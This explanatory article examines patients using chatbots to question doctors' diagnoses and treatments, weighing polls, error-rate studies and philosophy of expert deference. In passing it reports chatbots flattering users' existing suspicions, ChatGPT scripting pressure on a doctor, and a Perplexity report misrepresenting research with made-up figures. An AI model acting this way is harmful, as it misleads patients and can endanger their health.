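# When Lay People Use AI to Challenge Expert Judgment

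## What it means to challenge an expert with AI

In a lay challenge, a non-expert questions or rejects a professional's judgment about their own case. People made such challenges long before AI, with help from relatives, library books and later search engines. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can now give laypeople answers fitted to their particular case, in plain language, at any hour and for little or no money. Patients ask chatbots about their diagnoses and prescriptions, and clients and litigants ask about the advice they get from advisers and lawyers. This may lead to more accurate decisions, or it may mainly make people more confident.

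Cheryl Reed, a 59-year-old writer in Virginia, had her appendix out in September 2025, and her doctors put her on amiodarone, a drug that prevents a potentially dangerous abnormal heart rhythm. Her blood work then showed new abnormalities. She discussed them with ChatGPT and concluded that the drug was responsible. According to Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI* (2026), first published in The New York Times, she then asked the chatbot how to convince her doctor to take her off it. ChatGPT wrote a five-section plan and a script, and advised her to frame the request around lab evidence and patient safety, which would leave the doctor very little basis for objecting. The doctor was reluctant but eventually told her she could stop.

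That account doesn't show whether Reed was right. It includes no later test that would link the abnormal results to the drug, and no information about her heart rhythm afterwards. Her doctor made the decision she wanted, perhaps because she had pointed to something real, or perhaps because she was well prepared and therefore hard to refuse.

### Four things people do with a chatbot

Pollsters tend to count everything a patient does with a chatbot as "using AI for health." That label covers at least four different acts, which challenge the professional's judgment to very different degrees.

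Many people only want an explanation from AI. Burt Rosen, who has two kinds of cancer, gives it his test results and asks for plain English, sometimes in the voice of the comedian Jerry Seinfeld, which he finds easier to remember. He told NPR in Michigan Public's *'ChatGPT saved my life.'* (2026) that he no longer needs his oncologist to explain his scans, and that they spend the appointment planning what to do. Rosen is not disputing anything, though an explanation can be wrong, and it can start a dispute if it doesn't fit what the doctor said.

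Preparing questions goes a step further, because the patient means to take something back to the professional. When Catherine Rawson, 64, asked Microsoft's Copilot about the results of a cardiac stress test, the chatbot offered to draft a few pointed questions so that her doctors would not "gloss over anything". (Her doctor later confirmed Copilot's reading of the test.) That offer implies some suspicion, but the doctor still gets to answer. In *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), the Florida physician Naheed Ali makes a similar distinction, describing AI as a good way to prepare for an appointment but a poor way to end one.

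Someone who seeks a second opinion wants the chatbot's own judgment on the same facts, and how they ask matters a good deal. In Freethink's *Second opinions in the age of ChatGPT*, Adam Rodman, a Boston internist who studies medical AI, advises patients to supply as much context and objective data as possible, to make clear that they want to know what else the problem could be, and perhaps to leave out the assessment in the doctor's notes, which might sway the answer. A chatbot that has already been given the doctor's conclusion is a poor independent check on it. The same is presumably true of the patient's conclusion, which ChatGPT already had when Reed asked it for a way to convince her doctor.

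Challenging an expert can also mean refusing the professional's advice or replacing it with the chatbot's. Benjamin Tolchin, a neurologist and bioethicist at Yale, consulted on the case of an older woman who came to the hospital with difficulty breathing. Her medical team believed fluid was building up in her lungs and recommended a drug to flush it out. A relative wanted to follow ChatGPT's advice and give her more fluids, which Tolchin said could have been life-threatening. The hospital declined, and the family left to find a provider who agreed with the chatbot, but the next hospital declined too. According to Khaleej Times, Tolchin guessed that the relative never thought to tell ChatGPT about the woman's history of heart failure or the evidence of fluid in her lungs.

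Replacement can also happen when no professional is present to object. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over her death. They allege, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, that the chatbot designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

These acts overlap, and Reed's case went through several of them. Asking for an explanation does not meet the definition of a lay challenge. A refusal is always a challenge, while prepared questions and second opinions become challenges when the client uses them to dispute the professional's conclusion.

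### How many people do this, and why

About a third of American adults now ask chatbots health questions. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March and found that 32% had used AI for physical or mental health information or advice in the past year. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, by Associated Press reporters Swenson and Sanders (2026), cites a late 2025 Gallup poll that put the share for the past 30 days at roughly a quarter. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, by Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) of the Pew Research Center, reports that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The polls asked about different periods, so the figures are closer than they look. Use is also growing fast. In a separate poll in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults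 used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

The reason people give most often for using AI is speed. Among users in KFF's March poll, 65% said a major reason was wanting quick or immediate information, and 41% said it was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Another 28% said a major reason was receiving test results before they could discuss them with anyone. Fewer cited cost or access, with 19% saying they could not afford to see a provider and 18% saying they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. The latter share rises to 38% among users under 30. Only 18% said a major reason was that they thought AI was as reliable as a provider, although 65% considered this at least a minor reason.

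Swenson and Sanders report that roughly two in ten users told Gallup they turned to AI in part because a provider had ignored or dismissed them in the past. These people may well already disagree with a provider when they start using the chatbot.

The polls also show roughly how common each act is. In Pew's survey, 22% of adults had used a chatbot to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 20% to understand lab results. Preparation is common too. According to PhillyVoice, 59% of the people in Gallup's poll who had used AI for health advice had used it before seeing a doctor, and 56% afterwards. FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions* reports that 46% of this group felt more confident asking questions or talking to a medical professional.

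As for replacement, Gallup estimates that about 14 million adults skipped a provider visit after using AI. The survey question, in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, was about providers people would otherwise have seen. Some of those visits were surely unnecessary, but no poll can measure how many. None of these figures counts lay challenges specifically, since a person who skips a visit has replaced a judgment the doctor never made, and a person who reads up on a diagnosis may end up agreeing with it.

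Americans are warier of AI when their doctors use it. In another Pew report, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. About half expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors. 37% expected it to lead to better health outcomes for patients, and 36% expected worse. Yet Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of people who use chatbots for health call the information at least somewhat helpful.

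### Confidence and calibration

People who call an AI answer helpful are describing how it felt to them. Their confidence in judging answers calls for the same caution. In KFF's May poll, 69% of people who use AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, compared with 51% of people who use it less often or never. Regular users may have learned to spot errors, or they may only have grown comfortable. Finding out which would require comparing their confidence with a record of how often they were right.

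Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Suppose a patient says on ten occasions that she is 90% sure her doctor has made a mistake. She is well calibrated if the doctor was wrong on nine of them, but overconfident by 50 percentage points if the doctor was wrong on only four.

A chatbot could improve a person's accuracy while damaging their calibration (how closely their confidence matches their accuracy), or the reverse. Suppose a patient's opinions about her own case are right 50 times in 100, and she is, on average, 55% sure of them. With a chatbot's help, she is right 60 times in 100 and 85% sure. She is more accurate, but the gap between her confidence and her accuracy has grown from 5 points to 25, and she is now more likely to act on the 40 opinions that are wrong. Whether the chatbot appears to help or harm her therefore depends on whether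 accuracy or calibration is measured.

### Four outcomes, and what they add up to

If a professional's judgment is either right or wrong, and the client either challenges or accepts it, there are four possible outcomes. Real choices are often less clear-cut, because the best treatment can depend on what the patient values. Those choices call for shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose together. The table names the four outcomes and gives each a count from an invented example of 1,000 professional judgments.

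| | Client challenges | Client accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Professional is wrong (100) | Justified challenge: 60 | Missed error: 40 |
| Professional is right (900) | Mistaken challenge: 135 | Rightly accepted advice: 765 |

In this example, the professional is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. The client checks every judgment with an AI system and, as a result, challenges 60 of the 100 wrong judgments and 135 of the 900 right ones. The AI is reasonably good at detecting errors, since a wrong judgment is four times as likely to be challenged as a right one (60% against 15%). Even so, only 60 of the 195 challenges, or 31%, are justified. Right judgments outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces more unjustified challenges than justified ones.

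The effect of a challenge depends on who acts on it. If the client always overrules the professional, the 135 mistaken challenges turn right decisions into wrong ones. The 765 rightly accepted judgments stand, and the 60 justified challenges add at most 60 more right decisions. That makes at most 825, compared with 900 without AI. The total could be lower because a client who correctly sees that a diagnosis is wrong still has to find the right one.

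Suppose instead that the client brings each challenge to the professional, who reviews the case and accepts 80% of the justified challenges and 5% of the mistaken ones. This corrects 48 errors and turns about 7 correct decisions into errors. About 941 decisions are then correct, 116 more than if the client had used the same 195 challenges to overrule the professional.

That gain depends on how the professional responds. One who dismisses most challenges and accepts only 20% of the justified ones ends up at about 905, hardly better than if nobody had asked. One who gives in too easily does even worse. If he accepts more than about 36% of the mistaken challenges, he spoils more decisions than he corrects, and the client would have done better not to challenge him at all. Scripts designed to leave a doctor little room to argue push him toward giving in.

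The case for overruling looks much stronger when the professional makes more mistakes. If the professional is wrong in 400 of the 1,000 judgments, the same AI prompts 240 justified challenges and 90 mistaken ones, so 73% of challenges are justified. A client who overrules the professional in every challenge raises the number of right decisions from 600 to as many as 750.

Overruling professionals when they are challenged can help only if they are wrong often enough. Let *e* be the professional's error rate, *h* the share of wrong judgments that are challenged, and *f* the share of right judgments that are challenged. Overruling every challenged judgment corrects at most *e* × *h* of all judgments and reverses (1 − *e*) × *f* that were right, so the gain can exceed the loss only if *e* is greater than *f* / (*h* + *f*). If *h* is 0.60 and *f* is 0.15, the error rate must be above 20%.

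| Professional wrong in | Right with no challenges | Right if the client always overrules (at most) | Right if the professional re-examines (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 900 | 825 | 941 |
| 200 of 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 890 |
| 400 of 1,000 | 600 | 750 | 788 |

The bottom right figure is generous. It assumes that a professional who is wrong 40% of the time can tell good objections from bad ones as well as one who is wrong 10% of the time, which seems unlikely.

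All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate how sensible people can disagree sharply about using AI to challenge experts, because each could be right about the cases they know. A patient who has spent years with dismissive, hurried doctors is thinking of something like the bottom row, while a hospital physician who remembers the family that wanted more fluids is thinking of the top row.

Replacing the invented numbers with real ones would require knowing how accurate each side is on the disputed cases, not just on average. In the first version of the example, the professional is right 90% of the time overall but only 69% of the time on the judgments that are challenged. Similarly, a chatbot that does very well on medical exams could still be wrong in most of its disagreements with a competent doctor.

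The outcome also depends on whether people can tell a justified challenge from a mistaken one. Suppose the client in the first version could recognize and drop two thirds of the mistaken challenges while keeping all the justified ones. Overruling the professional would then yield up to 915 right decisions, slightly more than the professional would make alone. To do something like this, the client would have to be more confident in the justified challenges than in the mistaken ones. Researchers who study debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, face a similar problem.

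After the challenge, the client may decide, the original professional may reconsider, or the decision may go to someone else, such as another doctor or a court. Knowing who had formal authority does not always show who really decided. Reed's doctor made the final decision about the amiodarone, but an outsider cannot tell whether the doctor re-examined the case or simply gave way.

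## The view that AI helps people catch professional errors

Supporters of using AI to challenge experts argue that doctors are wrong often enough to matter. Patients, they say, have a personal stake in their own case and know things about it that a busy doctor does not. They add that second opinions often change a diagnosis, that AI models now diagnose about as well as doctors, and that many people have nobody else to ask. If all of this is true, a patient with a chatbot should catch errors that everyone else has missed.

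Dave deBronkart, a cancer survivor who writes about patients' use of AI, holds a version of this view. Medical training teaches doctors to consider common explanations ("horses") before rare ones ("zebras"), and a hurried doctor may stop at the common ones. "Turns out my doctors are really good at horses," deBronkart told NPR in an interview that Michigan Public carried. A chatbot can spend almost unlimited time on a question and covers far more diseases than one doctor regularly sees.

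The argument could apply equally to lawyers or financial advisers, but most of the evidence is about medicine, where a later test sometimes shows who was right.

### How often doctors are wrong

Most estimates of diagnostic error fall between 5% and 15%, depending on what researchers count. The OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* estimates that up to 15% of diagnoses are inaccurate, delayed or wrong. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 hospital patients (15%), and 43 of those 52 came to some harm. The usual estimate for American adults in outpatient care is about 5%, or 12 million people a year. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed, study says*, Mark Graber, who founded the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, put the rate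 at 10% to 20% of cases.

These numbers don't all measure the same thing, and some are based on weak evidence. The 5% is a share of patients per year, not of diagnoses. A much-publicized estimate that emergency departments misdiagnose 7.4 million Americans is an extrapolation from four small studies, all from outside the United States, according to *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*.

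Serious harm is also much rarer than error. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* cites a rate of 35.6 cases of avoidable significant harm per 100,000 patient-years in UK primary care, around 60% of them due to diagnostic error. That is about one case of avoidable significant harm from diagnostic error a year for every 4,700 patients.

Even so, the premise is sound. The National Academy of Medicine concluded in 2015 that most people will receive a wrong or late diagnosis at least once in their lives. But error rates like these are too low to make overruling doctors a good general policy. The threshold in the previous section's invented example was 20%, and even Graber's range only just reaches that.

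### What patients notice

Patients can catch mistakes in their doctors' notes because they see parts of their care that no single doctor sees, including what happens between appointments, and they know whether an examination described in the notes actually took place. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of patients at three American health systems that let people read their doctors' visit notes. Of the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note, 4,830 (21%) said they had found a mistake, not counting typos. Of those, 42% called the mistake serious, including 10% who called it very serious.

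Some patients found serious errors in their records. One patient's note said she did not have the BRCA1 mutation, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, when she did. Her provider was surprised and corrected the note immediately. Another patient saw that a detailed pathology report listed three positive lymph nodes, while the summary listed two. The difference changed the stage of the cancer and the treatment options, and the physician had read only the summary. A third was advised to end a pregnancy because no embryo was visible in a sac that her note recorded as 25 mm. She checked the ultrasound report, which gave the measurement as 2.5 mm.

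These patients answered the survey five years before ChatGPT existed, but they compared documents and worked out whether discrepancies mattered, which chatbots can help with. Medical knowledge also seems to help people find mistakes. Among respondents who worked in health care, 31% had found one, compared with 19% of other respondents. A chatbot might give patients without that background some of the same advantage.

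But Bell and colleagues did not check the reported mistakes against the facts. Only 22% of the people they invited responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been keener to respond. Other surveys have produced somewhat lower figures. In *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 18% of 445 patients had noticed errors in their records, and in *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 12% of 210 had. The second paper also cautions that some reported errors may really be disagreements with the doctor.

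Many of these mistakes were in the record rather than in the doctor's reasoning. A woman who knows she carries a BRCA1 mutation needs no expertise to see that her notes are wrong about it. Judging whether a doctor drew the wrong conclusion from correct facts is much harder for her, and people have traditionally asked another doctor to do that.

### What second opinions change

The best-known figures on second opinions come from a 2017 study at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota. Researchers compared the initial and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary care providers had referred to the clinic's internal medicine division in 2009 and 2010. According to the Inquirer, the two diagnoses were the same in 36 cases (12%) and distinctly different in 62 (21%). In the other 188, the first diagnosis was at least partly correct and the clinic refined it.

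According to the clinic's announcement, as many as 88% of patients go home with a new or refined diagnosis. For someone wondering whether their doctor is wrong, 21% is the more relevant number, but even that is too high for an ordinary appointment, because these patients' conditions were serious enough to deserve another look from leading specialists. "It's not going to be 20 percent wrong every time," said James Naessens, who led the study. The researchers also treated Mayo's diagnosis as correct, so any mistakes by its specialists would have counted against the first provider.

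People who seek a second opinion on their own initiative are more like chatbot users. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of such patients. In the studies that reported on diagnosis in general, the second doctor confirmed the original diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%.

Second opinions sometimes provide a diagnosis where the first doctor had none. In *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, 23 of 173 patients (13%) received a new diagnosis, but 21 of those 23 had arrived without one. Only two of the 26 patients who arrived with a diagnosis received a new one.

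Doctors seem to disagree more about treatment than about diagnosis. In a lung cancer study that Greenfield and colleagues reviewed, the second opinion differed from the first on 9% of diagnoses but on 37% of treatment recommendations. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* includes a study in which the second opinion supported surgery for 143 of 425 patients. Someone whose doctor recommends an operation therefore has a particularly good reason to get a second opinion.

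However, a chatbot can't do everything a second doctor does. In *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, second opinions led to an important change of diagnosis in 13 of 120 cancer cases. Nine of the 13 were colorectal, lung, or head and neck cancers, and in five of those nine the new doctors had used their own reading of the patient's scans. A patient who types the radiologist's conclusions into a chatbot gets an opinion that depends on the first reading, including any mistake in it.

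### How AI compares with doctors

The most realistic comparison so far took place in a Boston primary care clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a medical chatbot that Google built on its Gemini 2.5 models. One hundred adults with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. It asked about their symptoms and history, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The doctor or nurse practitioner received a transcript. A physician watched every conversation in case it became unsafe, and never had to stop one. Eight weeks after the appointment, three internists who had not seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed each patient's chart to establish the final diagnosis.

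AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 (90%) of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. Its first choice was right for 55 (56%). Other physicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of AMIE and the clinic's providers without knowing whose were whose. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the providers' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

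That is impressive for a chatbot that did not examine the patients, but the comparison was not fully independent. Providers could read AMIE's list before deciding on a diagnosis, and in 52 of the 98 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. If a provider adopted one of AMIE's suggestions in those cases, AMIE would have looked right even if it was wrong. AMIE also did well in the 46 cases that a test did confirm, though not quite as well. The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it cannot show whether AMIE led to better diagnoses.

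A patient who is thinking of challenging a doctor could draw good questions from AMIE's list, because it included the right answer in 90% of cases. But a patient who took the first item as the diagnosis would have been wrong in 43 of 98 cases.

Other comparisons favor AI more clearly. In *Dr. ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, University of Virginia physician Andrew Parsons describes an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 model was right on 78% of complex published cases and outperformed experienced doctors at diagnosing real emergency room patients. In a 2024 study, ChatGPT alone did better on complex cases than physicians, even when the physicians could use ChatGPT. Gemini 2.5 and o1 are both old models, so current ones probably do better.

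Some results are much worse. Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026) reports that all 21 models tested in one study failed more than 80% of the time at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions a patient could have. A 2025 review found accuracy ranging from 25% to 97.8%, with models outperforming clinicians in about a third of studies. These large differences are probably due as much to the tasks and scoring as to the models. AMIE, for example, could question the patient first, and it got credit for a near miss anywhere on its list.

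Doctors have a clearer advantage in weighing treatments. Parsons illustrates this with two 68-year-old men who have the same slow-growing prostate tumor. Fewer than 3 in 100 men in their position die of the cancer within 15 years, whether they treat it or monitor it, although monitoring roughly doubles the chance that it spreads. Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to live with an untreated cancer, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, a more immediate threat than the tumor, and has seen a friend come out of radiation weaker. His doctor, who has known him for years, recommends monitoring.

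Parsons argues that AI can present the statistics but lacks information about what a patient has been through or which risks he would accept. A patient can tell the AI which risks he would accept, and he knows his own values better than his doctor does. But Tomás would also have to realize that his heart failure matters to a decision about cancer, and the relative who asked ChatGPT about fluids may have left out a similar detail. If second opinions change treatment more often than diagnosis, people have most to gain from them on treatment, where AI is weaker.

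### People with nobody else to ask

A flawed second opinion may still be worth having if the alternative is none. Greenfield and colleagues found that people who get second opinions from doctors tend to be better educated and better off, and to live in central urban areas. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, points out in Khaleej Times that Americans sometimes wait months for a specialist and pay hundreds of dollars per visit. He told NPR's Katia Riddle, in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), that AI's advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. Laura Adams, an adviser to the National Academy of Medicine, similarly argues in Scientific American that the fair comparison is with reality, where the alternative may be no care at all, rather than with perfection.

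Robert Shpiner, a physician at UCLA, developed this point in "Why patients ask the chatbot first", a commentary that the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published in July 2026. According to GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), he argues that patients' growing reliance on chatbots is a sign of failing access to care, not simply a preference for the technology. In a passage that Patient Care Online quotes, he attributes the appeal of chatbots to their availability, not their wisdom. He agrees with the warnings about inaccuracy but considers them incomplete because they don't explain why people want chatbots. In an interview with the same outlet, he blamed 15-minute appointments, among other things. He wants doctors to treat whatever the patient found as part of the medical history, and to be willing to admit when the chatbot has raised something they hadn't considered.

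KFF's polling only partly fits this explanation, since far more users cited speed than cost or the lack of a doctor. But some people may want a quick answer because their next appointment is weeks away.

Poor access to professionals is a good reason to use AI, but it doesn't show that AI catches their errors. A patient without a doctor has no professional judgment to correct. Even when the patient has a doctor, the doctor may never hear the objection. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 42% of adults who asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a clinician. The argument from access is most relevant to people who have one doctor and cannot see a second.

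### Rescue stories

Much of the public enthusiasm for this view comes from individual stories. Bethany Crystal, who runs a consulting business in New York, woke from a nap to find red spots all over her legs. ChatGPT told her she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk. She went to the emergency room and was eventually diagnosed with immune thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare autoimmune disorder that can lower platelet counts and cause bleeding. She told NPR she might not have gone in time if ChatGPT had been less insistent.

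eWeek recounts a similar story from a Reddit user whose wife felt feverish after the removal of a cyst and wanted to wait it out. ChatGPT urged them to go to the emergency room, where it turned out that she had sepsis. Other users replied with stories of their own, including one about a rare condition that had stumped 17 doctors.

In both cases ChatGPT may well have saved a life, but neither account mentions a doctor who had advised staying at home. The chatbot corrected a layperson's inclination to wait. To show that AI caught a professional's error, a story would need to include the professional's original judgment, the chatbot's objection, and a later finding that showed which was right. Cheryl Reed's amiodarone story has the first two but not the third. The BRCA1 patient's story comes closer to a proven correction, but she didn't use AI.

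Successes are also more likely than failures to reach the public. Riddle cites OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information. If one in a million of them posted about an error it had helped them catch, there would be 40 new stories every day, and readers would learn nothing from them about everyone else's experience. People have little reason to post when a doctor clears up a chatbot's false alarm in five minutes, and those whom a chatbot wrongly reassured may not have found out yet.

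### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose a doctor and an AI system are each right in 85 of 100 cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. In about 13 cases only the doctor is wrong, and in about 13 others only the AI is wrong. When the two disagree, a patient therefore has little basis for choosing between them. But the disagreement raises the chance that her doctor is wrong from 15% to about half, which is more than enough reason to ask for another look.

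A more accurate AI strengthens the patient's position. If the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, then when only one of the AI and the doctor is right, it is the AI 77% of the time. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) reports that chatbots reached about 95% in a trial with complete written cases, but people who used the same chatbots to work through the cases identified the condition only about 34% of the time. If the patient were right only 34% of the time, the doctor would be the one who was right in 92% of the cases where only one of them was.

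Doctors' and AI's mistakes are also related, because both have trouble with illnesses that are rare or that patients describe vaguely. The AI will therefore catch fewer of a doctor's errors than would be expected from these figures.

People in that trial often gave the chatbot too little information, whereas AMIE asked patients for what it needed. A patient who already has the decisive fact, like the woman with the ultrasound report, needs such questions less. She mainly needs to know that 25 mm and 2.5 mm lead to different conclusions, and a chatbot can tell her that.

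## The view that AI gives people confidence they have not earned

The patient with the ultrasound report could check the chatbot's answer against a number on a page, but most patients who dispute a diagnosis have nothing so simple to check. Critics worry that a fluent answer makes these patients more confident without making them more likely to be right. Adam Rodman, the Boston internist who advises patients on getting second opinions from AI, shares this worry. He told Freethink that chatbots "can make patients confident while being more wrong" than the health website WebMD ever could.

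### The case for deferring

The philosophical argument behind this view is much older than chatbots. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asks how people can reasonably believe things without having the evidence themselves. He gives the example of his own belief that his irregular heartbeat is premature ventricular contraction, a type of early extra beat. He lacks the evidence for that diagnosis and might not understand it if he had it. But he can have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons for the diagnosis, because that person is trained and has investigated the matter.

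Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, because someone who insisted on independent judgment about everything would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs than those they could have taken from experts. In a footnote, he says that a patient who receives conflicting medical opinions should not diagnose himself, even after reading up on the problem. In his view, a layperson who picks a lesser expert over a greater one still does better than one who picks his own opinion.

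Overruling professionals does more harm than good when they are rarely wrong, which is consistent with Hardwig's view. But he asks for deference only on matters within the expert's expertise, so his view allows the woman who knew she carried a BRCA1 mutation to correct her notes. He also accepts that a layperson may raise a devastating objection, but argues that only someone with the expert's training can accurately judge its merit.

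In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip notes that much political commentary assumes ordinary people should defer to experts more than they do, and that the deadly effects of rejecting established science strengthen that assumption. His examples of disputed topics include vaccines and climate change, where a layperson who disagrees with the experts is disagreeing with the consensus of a whole field. One doctor's opinion about a patient deserves less deference than such a consensus.

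### A patient who did his own research

Joe Riley did what Hardwig advises against, though more carefully than most people would. Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, had chronic lymphocytic leukemia, a cancer of the white blood cells that often progresses slowly. According to The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), first published in The New York Times, his oncologist, Eddie Marzbani, told him in August 2024 it was time to start treatment. By his next visit, Riley was convinced he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which the cancer turns aggressive, and that the recommended treatment would make it worse. Marzbani saw no sign of the transformation in his symptoms, blood tests or scans.

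Riley had been asking several AI tools about his cancer, and he sent Marzbani a report from Perplexity, an AI search engine that cites its sources. He knew these tools make mistakes, and he often read the papers they cited. When his son Ben warned him that the report might be full of invented claims, Riley texted back that the evidence was "crystal clear" and attached one of the papers. Ben wrote to two researchers whose work the report cited. One, David Bond, did not recognize the report's summary of his research. He thought the other studies it cited had little to do with the question and some of its percentages were made up. Both researchers said Riley should listen to his oncologist.

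A Seattle man with leukemia put off treatment for about a year, though Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI* says he "reportedly refused treatment." He was frail and in failing health when he agreed to it, and he asked for a break after a few infusions. He died in December 2025, at 75, with leukemia listed as one of the causes. His son, Ben Riley, writes in *The role of AI in the death of my father*, "I don't think AI killed my father." Riley considers it possible, perhaps even likely, that his father, who feared hospitals, would have found some other research to justify waiting. But he also thinks that AI probably hastened his father's decline and added to his pain.

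The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when people who are competent in one field pass judgment on another. Riley had published around 50 research articles, mostly on how drug use affects the brain, so he could read a scientific paper. But recognizing that a study is irrelevant takes familiarity with leukemia research. Outsiders used to realize that they lacked expertise when they couldn't follow the jargon, and a chatbot removes that warning by explaining the jargon. Ballantyne and the psychologist David Dunning have also cautioned that people who start researching a subject for themselves often gain confidence faster than skill.

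Another philosopher, Neil Levy, argued in his 2022 paper "Do your own research!" that lay research on expert topics tends to undermine knowledge. He thinks it can still improve people's understanding, as long as they explore the subject without expecting to confirm or overturn what experts say. Burt Rosen uses AI in roughly this way. He asks it to explain his scans and leaves treatment decisions for his appointments.

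### Choosing between a doctor and a chatbot

Always deferring to experts fails when they disagree or share a bias. A lung cancer patient whose two doctors recommend different treatments cannot defer to both. Hardwig admits that finding the best expert can be excruciatingly hard, and that laypeople cannot defer to experts if they cannot find out who the experts are.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could be justified in trusting one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He had human experts in mind, but a patient whose doctor and chatbot disagree faces a similar choice.

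Arguments are hard for a novice to use because they rest largely on statements that only someone in the field can assess. Goldman points out that a novice may understand such a statement and still be unable to tell whether it is true. A chatbot can put almost any medical claim into plain language, but that does not help the patient check it. Riley understood the claim that his treatment would make Richter's transformation worse, but it took a specialist like Bond to see that the research did not support the claim.

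Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how a debate goes. An expert who rebuts every point the other side makes, and whose own points go unanswered, probably knows more. Goldman is much more cautious about quick and smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. A chatbot gives quick, smooth replies to nearly everything, so a patient can infer very little from getting one. The debate is also unequal, because the doctor may have only 15 minutes while the patient can consult the chatbot all evening, and the chatbot usually receives the doctor's side only as the patient remembers it.

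Scientific American reports that researchers suggest asking a different chatbot for a "second opinion". But Goldman warns that agreement is worth little when it comes from people who would have agreed anyway. For example, if a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement gives no extra reason to believe him, however many followers he has.

He shows this with probabilities. Suppose source X asserts a claim, H. The odds that H is true should then be multiplied by

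P(X asserts H, if H is true) / P(X asserts H, if H is false).

If source Y agrees, the odds should be multiplied again, by

P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false).

If Y is as likely to agree with X's mistakes as with X's correct answers, the second ratio is 1, and Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right.

Suppose a patient thinks there is a 50% chance that her diagnosis is wrong. She asks a chatbot that objects to 80% of wrong diagnoses and 20% of right ones, and it objects to hers. The chance that the diagnosis is wrong is now 80%. If a second chatbot, equally accurate and with errors independent of the first one's, also objects, the chance rises to 94%. But companies train their chatbots on much of the same text. If the second chatbot agrees with 95% of the first one's correct objections and 80% of its mistaken ones, its objection raises the chance only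 to about 83%.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A guru's followers can provide some evidence if they chose him carefully, because their choice suggests that he is reliable. But that is no reason to give extra weight to two chatbots that make the same mistake because they learned from the same web pages.

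Credentials let a novice rely on the judgment of people who can assess an expert. A chatbot's closest equivalent is a high score on a medical exam, which shows that it can answer complete written questions but not that it can get the right facts from a worried patient. Robert Wachter, the San Francisco physician, suggests in Scientific American that some models might eventually go through board certification as doctors do. A chatbot's answer can also gain authority by citing people with credentials. Riley's report cited real specialists in his disease without revealing that they disagreed with it.

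To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs. Among studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. A patient whose surgeon recommends surgery might reasonably want advice from a source that doesn't profit from operating, such as a chatbot. But the company that runs the chatbot wants people to keep using it, and chatbots tend to agree with their users, which biases them toward whatever the patient already suspects. Goldman adds that a bias is especially hard for a novice to detect when a whole field shares it, because the other experts will have it too. A chatbot that learned from the field's publications very likely has the same bias.

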